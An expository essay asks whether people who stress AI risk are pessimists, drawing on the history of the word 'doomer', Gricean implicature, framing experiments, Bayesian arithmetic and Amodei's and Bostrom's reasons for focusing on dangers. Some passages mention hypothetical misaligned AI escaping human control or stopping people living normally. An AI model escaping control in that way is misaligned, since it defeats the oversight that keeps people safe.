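# Does stressing the risks of AI mean being pessimistic about it?

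## What "pessimism about AI" can mean

Much of the writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deals with what could go wrong, such as systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon or take over a state. Readers often conclude that the writers are pessimists who expect AI to turn out badly, and some of the writers object.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do for health, poverty and government. He opened by complaining that because he talks so much about risk, people sometimes take him for a "doomer" who expects AI to do more harm than good. He wrote that this was not his view. He saw the risks as the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future, and he thought most people underestimated both the possible benefits and the possible harms. In January 2026 he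 published a companion essay about the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted him among the industry's most vocal figures on risk and reported that he insists he is optimistic.

A chief executive with a product to sell has reasons to sound hopeful, so his denial settles little by itself. But it raises the question of what he would have to believe to count as a pessimist, and the answer does not depend on his sincerity. Pessimism can mean any of several beliefs, and a person can hold one without the others.

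### The terms of the dispute

Most of the argument concerns AI more capable than people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Amodei's threshold is what he calls "powerful AI", a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could work alone on a task for weeks, and could run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend, and a misaligned system is one that pursues other goals. An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently and drastically limit what humanity can become. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

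P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number looks more exact than it is, because people attach it to different events over different periods. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes two examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave "maybe 20%" for a much broader event in the coming year, in which misaligned AI stops people from going about life normally, whether because they are dead or because a war has started. Because the events and periods differ, the two figures don't show which man is more pessimistic.

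### Where "doomer" came from

The word *doomer* is older than the argument about AI. Merriam-Webster's entry lists two early senses, a person who pronounces a legal sentence and a person who foretells misfortune. The modern use took shape among people who feared the world was running out of oil. Barry Popik, who collects dated citations of words, found very few uses before 2005 and then repeated uses on a message board about "peak oil", the point after which world production would start to fall. On 23 February 2005, a member of that board sorted its best-known posters by what they expected. Optimists expected no effects, moderates expected serious but survivable effects, and doomers expected the end of the human race.

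In that list, "doomer" described people by what they predicted. A month later, another member used it to describe a type of character. This member rejected a fellow poster's claim to be a doomer, arguing that doomers "slink into their holes", whereas someone who had written a book and hundreds of posts was a fighter. Both uses have survived. The label also spread to people who despaired about the climate, and by 2018 4chan users were sharing a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. Merriam-Webster now defines the word as "an extreme pessimist", often one who believes that nothing can be done, and suggests that "boomer" may have influenced it.

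In the AI dispute, "doomer" is mostly an insult. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay attacking what Fortune (2023) called "doomer" myths, and Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes him calling people who raised concerns about AI a "cult". When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, one young entrepreneur responded with a post about a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", which The Independent reproduced. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, in Citation Needed, describes accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, dismissing their opponents as "doomers" or "decels" (decelerationists).

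Others use "doomer" more loosely. Journalists treat it as an ordinary name for a camp, as in Wong's (2025) Atlantic article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, finds "doomerism" in the language of the executives building the technology. The opposite camp also has an unfriendly name, which appears in the headline of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

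Because of this history, calling someone a "doomer" gives little information about their forecast. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get someone called one. Some people think extinction is plausible enough to justify real sacrifices to prevent it, some think it is highly probable but still worth fighting, and a few think it is inevitable, though the article calls such fatalism uncommon where AI is concerned. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed alternative labels based on p(doom). People are "AGI-wary" at around 2 to 20 percent, "AGI-alarmed" from there to about 80, and "AGI-grim" above that. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Bensinger has separate terms for what people want done about AGI, because "doomer" conflates a high p(doom) with a wish to delay the technology. None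 of these alternatives has caught on.

### Four kinds of pessimist

A person can be pessimistic about the technology itself and doubt that it will ever achieve much. Ingram reports in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in computer science, called warnings of existential risk "complete B.S." LeCun said that before worrying about superintelligence, people needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also responds to forecasts of catastrophe by doubting that superintelligence is coming. Both judgments predate the advances of 2026 and have held up poorly. As early as that January, Amodei wrote that AI was making progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to it.

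Someone can doubt that AI will advance quickly and still worry about its consequences. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mocks predictions of AGI within two or three years and rejects the label "doomer". He also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, because even ten or twenty years would not be long.

Most people take "pessimism about AI" to mean the belief that AI will probably leave the world worse off. Someone can believe this without expecting superintelligence. They may expect unemployment, surveillance or automated weapons to do the harm, even if AI systems become no more capable than those already on sale.

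Some pessimistic forecasts are conditional, meaning that they give the probability of an outcome only if something else happens. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that on the current path a system able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would arrive in 2027. If developers then used that system to make AI improve itself, the group wrote, "we're in a very bad position". An overall forecast must also account for how likely the condition is. Suppose a writer gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if a company builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 20 percent chance that any company does so. The probability of catastrophe by that route is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. A reader who hears only the 90 percent figure will think the writer expects catastrophe.

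Readers can miss the condition in a conditional forecast. El Louadi summarises two works from 2025 as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but one of them is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title begins "If Anyone Builds It". Hopeful forecasts can be conditional too. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". He and a writer with the grimmest conditional forecast could in principle agree about the consequences of care and haste, and disagree only about which the world will choose.

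Finally, pessimism can be a temperament, a habit of expecting the worst from everything. Some people who fear AI clearly lack this habit. In an August 2023 post that Dazed reprinted, Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days later that year, called himself a doomer but said he was basically an accelerationist on "literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level general AI. According to AISafety.info, many people called doomers are like this, optimistic about progress with one exception. Tone is also a poor guide to how much danger someone sees. Wennerberg complained that Hubinger had announced a better than one-in-ten chance of human extinction as if it were a fun piece of trivia.

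### Power and outcome

Public argument is mostly about two of these beliefs, and people often confuse them. Capability optimism is the belief that AI will become very powerful, whatever its effects. Outcome optimism is the belief that the effects of powerful AI will probably be good. If we widen outcome optimism to cover whatever AI gets built, powerful or not, there are four possible positions, because a person can hold both beliefs, either one alone, or neither.

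| | Expects mostly good effects | Expects mostly bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| Expects very powerful AI | Accelerationists such as Andreessen; also Amodei, provided that people act with care | Forecasters of catastrophe such as Yudkowsky |
| Doubts that AI will be very powerful | People who see a useful, ordinary tool | The "AI ethics" camp and other critics of present harms |

Andreessen is easy to place. He wrote in his essay that AI can "make everything we care about better", a phrase Andreessen and Casado (2023) used to introduce their conversation about the essay in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. LeCun fits the lower left cell only partly, because someone can dismiss a catastrophe without promising a benefit.

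Newcomers tend to overlook the lower right cell. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, describes the researchers and advocates known for "AI ethics" as people who favour regulation but think the speed of progress is overstated, and who have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or as a scam that draws attention from immediate threats. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, rejects the choice between apocalypse and redemption because it leaves out data centers and AI weapons. These critics are pessimists about AI by any ordinary standard, but they have little patience with the people in the cell above them. The audience at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx laughed when wennerberg asked why the two groups of protesters had so little to do with each other.

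The top row's premise divides them. Anyone who warns that a superintelligence might overpower humanity must think that AI could become powerful enough to do it. According to the Social Science Research Council overview of the doomer scenario, optimists and doomers both expect systems that surpass human intelligence but disagree about what comes next. Amodei makes this shared premise plain by using the same definition of "powerful AI" in the essay about his fears as in the essay about his hopes, so the same machine might end disease or end civilisation. He allows that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, but a fair chance that it will is enough to make the warning reasonable. Even so, a person who gives such a warning has rejected the first kind of pessimism, the doubt that AI will amount to much.

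A person's p(doom) alone does not determine whether they are an outcome optimist or pessimist. A researcher might see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a 25 percent chance of lesser harms, and a 65 percent chance that AI leaves people clearly better off. She is an outcome optimist, because she thinks a good outcome is nearly twice as likely as a bad one (65 against 35). If she instead put lesser harms at 60 percent and the good outcome at 30, she would be a pessimist with the same p(doom).

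Some of the confusion comes from the verb "expect". In everyday speech, to expect something is to think it likely, but in decision theory the expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the good outcome scores +1, the lesser harms −1 and the catastrophe, which nobody can undo, −20, the first researcher's expected value is 0.65 − 0.25 − 2, or −1.6. She thinks things will probably go well, but she also thinks the gamble as it stands is terrible. The scores are invented, and someone who minded extinction less could get a positive value. But a person with her beliefs could spend a whole career warning about AI and campaigning for delay without ever thinking that failure was more likely than success.

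Amodei and Yudkowsky have both written at length about how AI could go wrong, but they differ on how likely that is. An outsider can observe a person's emphasis on risk, meaning the share of their writing, speech or work that goes to what could go wrong. Expectation of failure, the belief that a bad outcome is more likely than a good one, is harder to observe unless the person states it. How reliably can we infer someone's expectation of failure from their emphasis on risk?

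## How listeners infer a forecast from what a speaker stresses

Listeners have good reason to treat emphasis as a clue to belief, because what people believe affects what they choose to talk about. If a friend comes back from viewing a flat and talks only about the damp, you can guess that she dislikes the flat, even if she never says so. Listeners reason the same way when they hear a researcher talk only about how AI could go wrong and conclude that she expects it to. The inference is weaker if she might have had other reasons to talk about risk.

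### The assumption of relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how hearers infer things a speaker never said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he began by noting that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree. From this he drew a Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should contribute whatever the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists the more specific maxims under it. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). People often break these maxims, but hearers normally assume that a speaker is following them and infer what the speaker must think if so. Grice called what they infer a conversational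 implicature.

Suppose a radio host asks a columnist how AI will turn out, and she spends her ten minutes on cyberattacks, engineered viruses and systems that escape control. A listener might conclude that she thinks AI will probably go badly. The listener reasons that she shows no sign of being unhelpful, so she is presumably giving the most informative answer she can. If she thought AI would probably go well, she would have said so, because leaving it out would mislead her audience.

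This reasoning depends heavily on the host's question. If he had asked what parliament should guard against, the same ten minutes would have implied nothing about her forecast. Readers of an essay usually aren't told which question the writer is answering, so they have to guess, and "What is going to happen?" probably comes to mind more easily than "What should we fix first?"

The listener also assumes that the columnist had good news to give. Under the maxim of quality, someone who has spent years studying how AI systems fail, and knows little about drug discovery, should not make claims about cures. If she is silent about them for that reason, her silence is not evidence that she is pessimistic.

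A speaker can also cancel an implicature explicitly. Amodei did this when he opened his 2024 essay by denying that he was a pessimist. This didn't contradict his earlier warnings, because saying that something could happen doesn't mean saying that it probably will.

### What a choice of description gives away

Grice's account explains why listeners draw such inferences, but not how accurate the inferences are. Psychologists have studied their accuracy in a simpler setting, where a speaker chooses between two descriptions that are either both true or both false. People prefer ground beef labeled 75 percent lean to the same beef labeled 25 percent fat. They are also more willing to accept a medical treatment when told that 80 percent of patients survive than when told that 20 percent die. Researchers call these framing effects, and for decades most psychologists treated them as failures of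 reason, since the facts are the same either way.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that this was the wrong standard because a listener learns both the fact and how the speaker chose to put it. Two descriptions are equivalent for the listener only if that choice reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie recount in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, each participant rolled a die six times and then described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, so the results were often surprising. When each colour came up three times, 83 percent of the people whose die had one black side reported that black had come up three times out of six, compared with 36 percent of those whose die had five. Speakers tended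 to mention black when it had come up more often than they had reason to expect.

To test listeners, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full glass of water and an empty one. They asked participants to pour water from one glass to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Those who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. The same thing happened with quarters and three-quarters, and questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about. Listeners had picked up on the pattern in how speakers use these phrases, apparently without noticing it.

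These results support a narrower inference than the one people draw about AI. A listener who hears a cup called "half-empty" can infer that it holds less than it did, but not that it is mostly empty. Similarly, when a researcher brings up the risk of catastrophe, a listener can infer that she thinks the risk is higher than people normally suppose. If most people put the chance near zero and she puts it at 5 percent, she has ample reason to mention it even though she thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

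What speakers stress also depends on things other than surprise. In another of the 2006 experiments, participants read about a research and development team and then described its record to an imaginary supervisor. Half read about a brilliant team with revolutionary successes and half about an incompetent one, but both teams succeeded equally often. Participants were much more likely to describe the record as a success rate when the team was brilliant. Sher and McKenzie propose that speakers describe a thing by whichever attribute stands out to them, and that an attribute can stand out because it is dramatic as well as because it is common. They suspected that if a football team's wins were spectacular and its losses dull, people would talk about its wins. Human extinction is about as dramatic as an outcome can be, so it could dominate what someone says about AI even if she thought it unlikely.

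What a speaker wants can also affect what she stresses. Sher and McKenzie described two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Participants said which program they preferred and then described both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81 percent described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie treat this work as preliminary. If it holds up, emphasis may reveal what a speaker wants the audience to do rather than what she expects to happen.

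Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether inferences of this kind are enough to change someone's judgment. They told some students that a basketball player had made 40 percent of his shots and others that he had missed 60 percent, and asked both groups how a typical player did. Students who read "missed" assumed a higher standard, guessing on average that typical players made 49 percent of their shots, against 42 percent among those who read "made". The researchers then passed each guess to a new student, who read both descriptions of the player and rated his value. These students saw no slanted wording, but they rated the player at 5.50 out of 10 when the guess came from someone who had read "made" and at 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed".

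Traditional accounts of framing hold that a word like "lean" simply calls up pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that these accounts leave out the listener's reasoning about the speaker. Leong and colleagues' result supports the objection, but associations may still explain part of the effect, since ordinary framing produced a somewhat larger gap in the same study.

In their second experiment, people who knew basketball well were less affected by the wording. They already had a good idea of how many shots a typical player makes, so they had less to learn from the speaker's choice of words. If AI is similar, newcomers will read the most into a researcher's choice of subject, because they know least about what AI researchers normally discuss.

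### The inference in numbers

The core of Sher and McKenzie's argument applies to writers on AI, even though they choose a subject and not just between two descriptions of one fact. An essay about engineered viruses makes different claims from an essay about curing cancer. But if people are more likely to make a choice when they hold a belief than when they don't, seeing that choice should make us more confident that they hold the belief.

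Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30 percent is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If we call anyone who expects failure a pessimist and everyone else an optimist, the rule is:

odds of pessimist after hearing her = odds of pessimist before × P(stresses risk | pessimist) / P(stresses risk | optimist)

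The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. If pessimists and optimists are equally likely to stress risk, the ratio is 1, and hearing someone stress risk is no evidence of whether they are a pessimist or an optimist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of general commentators on technology are pessimists about AI and the rest are optimists. Suppose also that 90 percent of the pessimists stress risk, compared with 20 percent of the optimists. Before a commentator speaks, the odds that she is a pessimist are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If she stresses risk, those odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The new odds are about 1.93, a probability of 66 percent, so a listener would be right to think that she is probably a pessimist.

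Now suppose that the speaker is a professional safety researcher. Her employer pays her to study how AI systems fail, so she will almost certainly write about risk whatever she expects. Say that 95 percent of the pessimists in her job stress risk and 85 percent of the optimists do. The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, and a 30 percent starting probability rises only to 32 percent. The same calculation with a thousand people of each kind looks like this:

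| Invented figures | General commentators | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 300 | 300 |
| Pessimists who stress risk | 270 | 285 |
| Optimists who stress risk | 140 | 595 |
| Pessimists as a share of all who stress risk | 66% | 32% |

The pessimists behave almost identically in the two columns, so nearly all of the difference comes from the optimists. A listener who asks only whether a pessimist would talk like this learns little, because the answer is always yes. It is much more useful to ask how an optimist with the same job would talk. When a person's job explains her emphasis on risk, the emphasis is weak evidence about her forecast.

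Pessimists are plausibly more likely to go into safety research, in which case the two columns should not start from the same 30 percent. If they are twice as likely as optimists to choose the career, learning that a speaker works in AI safety raises the probability that she is a pessimist from 30 to about 46 percent. Her emphasis on risk then raises it to about 49 percent. So the listener may have good reason to suspect pessimism, but mostly because of her choice of career and hardly at all because of what she writes once she has the job. How strongly expectations affect that choice is an empirical question, and people can go into safety work for other reasons.

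Repetition can also mislead. A listener who hears the general commentator stress risk on two occasions might apply the ratio of 4.5 twice and arrive at a 90 percent probability that she is a pessimist. That would be correct only if, among pessimists and non-pessimists alike, stressing risk once made a speaker no more likely to stress it again. Usually the occasions are related. If an editor has given her a column about the dangers of technology, for example, she will probably stress risk in article after article whether or not she is a pessimist, so the later articles add little evidence.

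Any other motive that leads optimists to stress risks weakens the evidence of pessimism in the same way. For example, if a company gains by making its product sound dangerously powerful, its optimistic executives will talk about danger too.

### One feeling for risk and benefit

The listener's feelings about the technology may lead to the same conclusion as their reasoning about the speaker.

Among the activities that people tolerate, riskier ones probably tend to be more beneficial, because societies tend to ban dangerous activities that aren't useful. Yet when researchers ask people to rate technologies, they usually rate the ones they consider riskier as less beneficial. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this inverse relation to people's overall evaluation of each item. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked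 it did the opposite. This habit of judging risks and benefits by one overall feeling is called the affect heuristic.

The 1994 results could also mean that people were deliberately weighing risks against benefits and reporting the net result for both. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* by asking 54 students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. If deliberate weighing produced the inverse relation, time pressure should have weakened it, but the relation became stronger. The researchers calculated the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings for each item, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. The average was −0.12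 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71.

A second analysis of the same ratings gave a smaller difference between the two groups. The researchers calculated the correlation across items for each student, excluding two outliers. It averaged −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, a difference of only borderline significance. The inverse relation therefore held without time pressure, though time pressure seems to have strengthened it. People who skim headlines about AI are presumably more like the hurried students.

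In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave more than 200 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read about only high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, and rated both risk and benefit on ten-point scales before and after reading. A reassuring text about the safety of nuclear power lowered the average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. The text did not discuss benefits, but it also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. The alarming texts lowered benefit ratings for all three technologies.

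The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. In 45 percent of those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts. It moved the opposite way in 23 percent and did not change in the rest.

More than twenty years later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample, 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. Reading that a technology was risky lowered its benefit rating by about one point out of ten. Reading that it was safe raised the benefit rating by about three-quarters of a point, and reading that it was highly beneficial lowered the risk rating by about 0.6. Reading that it had few benefits did not raise the risk rating. If feeling alone linked the two ratings, that last text should have raised it, unless news of small benefits is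 too dull to change how people feel. Efendic and colleagues offer that as one possible explanation and say their results do not prove that feeling is the cause.

Finucane and colleagues told their students in advance that the technologies also had benefits, which the texts about risk would leave out. The students' ratings of the benefits fell anyway. This is evidence against the idea that readers, like the listeners in the framing experiments, take a text that mentions nothing good as a sign that there is little good to report. Opening a text on AI risk with a sentence acknowledging the benefits may therefore do less than the writer hopes.

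Both experiments measured what readers thought of a technology, not what they thought the writer believed. Extending the results to readers' beliefs about the writer is a conjecture, though an easy one to make. People who see fewer benefits in AI when they see greater risks will naturally suppose that others think the same way. They would then assume that someone who talks about enormous risks sees few benefits, and a person with both views is a pessimist by almost any definition.

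### Perceived risks and benefits of AI

Recent research gives only partial support for an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit for AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites a nationally representative German study of 71 uses of AI, in which people rated deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit to society. This fits the pattern, but the two ratings need not come from a single feeling. People may have sound reasons to think an automated judge would be both dangerous and not very useful. The German study also found that the trade-off between risk and benefit depended on the context.

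The closest recent parallel to the experiments on nuclear power is a study of factory robots. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had about 1,150 Germans read a mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people. The article was either favourable or unfavourable, and dealt with safety, jobs or workers' autonomy. People who read an unfavourable article rated the robots' benefits at 62.8 percent of the scale on average, against 64.8 percent for those who read a favourable one. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small. It is also hard to interpret, because the favourable articles described actual gains, such as fewer serious injuries, so the articles differed in more than how they described the risks.

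Brauner and colleagues found a larger difference in how people combined risks and benefits into an overall judgment of the robots' value. Readers of favourable articles weighed the two independently, while readers of unfavourable articles gave perceived benefits less weight when they perceived high risks. This suggests that bad news can reduce the weight people give to benefits while barely changing their view of them.

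Surveys about AI give some reason to treat judgments of its risks and benefits as separate. *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, found that people saw greater benefits if they had used chatbots before or had more trust in institutions. People with more education and people on the political left saw greater risks. Because the two ratings varied with different factors, it is less likely that one feeling accounts for both, though they could still be inversely related.

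*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, with four questions for each, because a person may rate both high or both low. Amodei would presumably score near the top on both. A listener who heard only his answers about risk, and inferred the rest from a general feeling about AI, would wrongly conclude that he expects few benefits.

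## Why attention can go to risk even when success is expected

Someone who expects both great benefits and great dangers from AI still has to decide which to write about. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devoted most of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to the dangers. He explained why in an afterword to the 2016 paperback, in a passage that Simeone (2021) quotes in *What is more urgent for AI research*. Bostrom wrote that people might get by with a vague sense of the great things to hope for if the arrival of machine intelligence went well. It seemed "more urgent" at that point in history to develop "a precise detailed understanding of what specific things could go wrong", so that people could avoid them.

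This argument does not depend on failure being likely. Bostrom is comparing how useful it is to know about success and about failure. People can work toward a good future without a detailed picture of it, but they will struggle to prevent a failure that nobody has described.

On his website, Bostrom says the point of his 2002 paper on existential risks was not "to welter in doom and gloom" but to find the biggest dangers and ways of reducing them. Early in *Superintelligence* (2014), he discusses an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. He writes that people should examine the prospect "with the utmost seriousness" even if they knew its probability was only moderately small.

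Readers had some reason to take Bostrom for a pessimist. In the book's closing pages, included in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), he compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" and calls the chance that everyone will have the sense to put it down "almost negligible". The Financial Times noted his reputation as a "doomster" in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), but reported that he began the interview by emphasising AI's extraordinary promise. In Andy Fitch's interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said that when he tried to convey how good the future could be, he sometimes felt as if he were "living in a room with a low ceiling". So he seems to have found the benefits harder to write about than the risks, as well as less urgent.

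### Amodei's reasons

In his 2024 essay, Amodei gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of powerful AI. The first was leverage. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits whatever he did, whereas people's actions could greatly change how likely the risks were. He also did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own industry, or like someone trying to distract people from the downsides. He disliked the grandiosity of public figures who talk about AI like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thought talk of uploaded minds and space exploration sounded so much like science fiction that people took the underlying claims less seriously.

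Of Amodei's reasons, only leverage is about where effort does the most good. The others are about how praise of AI sounds, and would apply even if he were certain that everything would turn out well. They also apply less to other people. An academic with no shares in an AI company can describe what AI might do for medicine without seeming to advertise it. Amodei still went on to write at length about the benefits, because he thought people needed hope as well as fear.

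Amodei (2026) returned to leverage two years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and governments do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If it were, people could decide whether to roll, but studying how the roll might go badly would achieve very little. Whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a system depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks very small.

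Amodei has a stake in the odds being changeable. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry, which would be wrong if the odds were fixed. He describes ways people's choices could change the odds, but he doesn't measure how much they do.

### The arithmetic of leverage

A simple model shows why the size of the effect matters so much. Let *p* be the probability of disaster and *V* the value of the future if there is no disaster. If a disaster leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is:

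(1 − *p*) × *V*

Suppose that *p* is 10 percent, so the expected value is 0.9*V*. Someone can use one unit of effort, perhaps a year of work, either to make disaster less likely or to make success better. The effects in this table are invented.

| What the effort does | New expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts *p* from 10% to 9% | 0.91*V* | 0.01*V* |
| Raises *V* by 0.1% | 0.9009*V* | 0.0009*V* |
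| Cuts *p* from 10% to 9.99% | 0.9001*V* | 0.0001*V* |

The better option depends on how far the person can cut *p*. The two options do equal good if a year of work can cut it by 0.09 percentage points. A cut of a full percentage point would do about eleven times as much good as the work on benefits, but if she can cut *p* by only a hundredth of a point, the work on benefits does nine times as much good. She believes in a 90 percent chance of success in all these cases.

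Every gain in the table is a multiple of *V*, so the size of *V* doesn't affect the comparison. Compared with someone who has modest hopes, a person who expects AI to end all disease has more reason to care about both benefits and risks, but no more reason to work on benefits instead of risks.

The level of *p* matters a little. Improvements to a good future only matter if that future arrives, so they are worth less to people who think disaster is likely. At a *p* of 50 percent, reducing the risk by 0.05 percentage points would be worth as much as the same amount of work on benefits. At 90 percent, a reduction of 0.01 points would be enough. But the threshold is only nine times higher for an optimist than for an extreme pessimist, and reasonable people could easily disagree by more than that about how much a year of safety research achieves.

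Someone who puts *p* at one in a million should not work on the risk, because even eliminating it would lower the chance of disaster by only one in a million. Someone who thinks disaster is certain whatever anyone does has no reason to work on it either. On this model, people who work to prevent disaster therefore think prevention is possible.

The level of *p* matters more if large risks are easier to reduce than small ones. Suppose a year of work on risk removes 1 percent of whatever risk there is. If *p* is 50 percent, this gains 0.005*V*, ten times as much as the work on benefits. If *p* is 1 percent, it gains 0.0001*V*, about a tenth as much as the work on benefits. Emphasis on risk is then some evidence of a higher *p*. But work on risk gains more than work on benefits once *p* passes about 9 percent, so a person could reasonably devote herself to it while thinking that success was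 ten times as likely as failure.

### Whether the benefits will come anyway

Amodei's claim about markets is a version of a point Bostrom makes about research in general. In one of the *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner than we otherwise would. If others would soon have solved the problem anyway, solving it first usually does little good. Similarly, if a dozen companies are racing to build an AI that designs drugs, an essay about the benefits of those drugs is unlikely to make them arrive much sooner.

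But some benefits arrive very late without help, as Amodei's examples in the same essay show. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. He thinks regulation or misplaced fears have substantially reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, and that bureaucracy around clinical trials causes unnecessary delay. He claimed only that "many (not all)" of the benefits seem inevitable. Where patients are too poor to pay for a treatment, or the law or public opinion blocks it, someone who works on benefits may be able to make a large difference.

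The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further. In 2015, Simeone recounts, Floridi called discussion of an intelligence explosion "irresponsibly distracting" when digital technology was already causing serious problems. Five years later he argued that humanity needed all the good technology it could develop, and that alarm about superintelligence was making the public fear progress. His first complaint suggests an option missing from the model, which is to put effort into the harms AI is doing now. Simeone responds with a 2019 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who think present and long-term problems overlap. They argue that safety research on present systems could provide a framework for later ones, and that the distant future can arrive unpredictably, which seven years of progress in AI have borne out.

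Markets also supply some safety. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. To the extent that customers and employees reward caution, companies will reduce risks even if nobody writes about them. But Amodei also says that competition pushes companies to cut corners. Another reason to expect the market to undersupply safety is that a company keeps much of the profit from a useful product, while other people bear nearly all of the loss if the product causes a worldwide catastrophe.

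### Whether anyone can lower the risk

The leverage argument depends most on the claim that people can reduce *p*, which is also its hardest claim to test. Researchers can measure whether a safeguard stops a system from answering dangerous questions, but they can't rerun history to see how much the safeguard changed the probability of disaster. In the table, the answer reversed when the cut in *p* went from one point to a hundredth of a point, and no one can currently measure *p* well enough to tell those two cuts apart.

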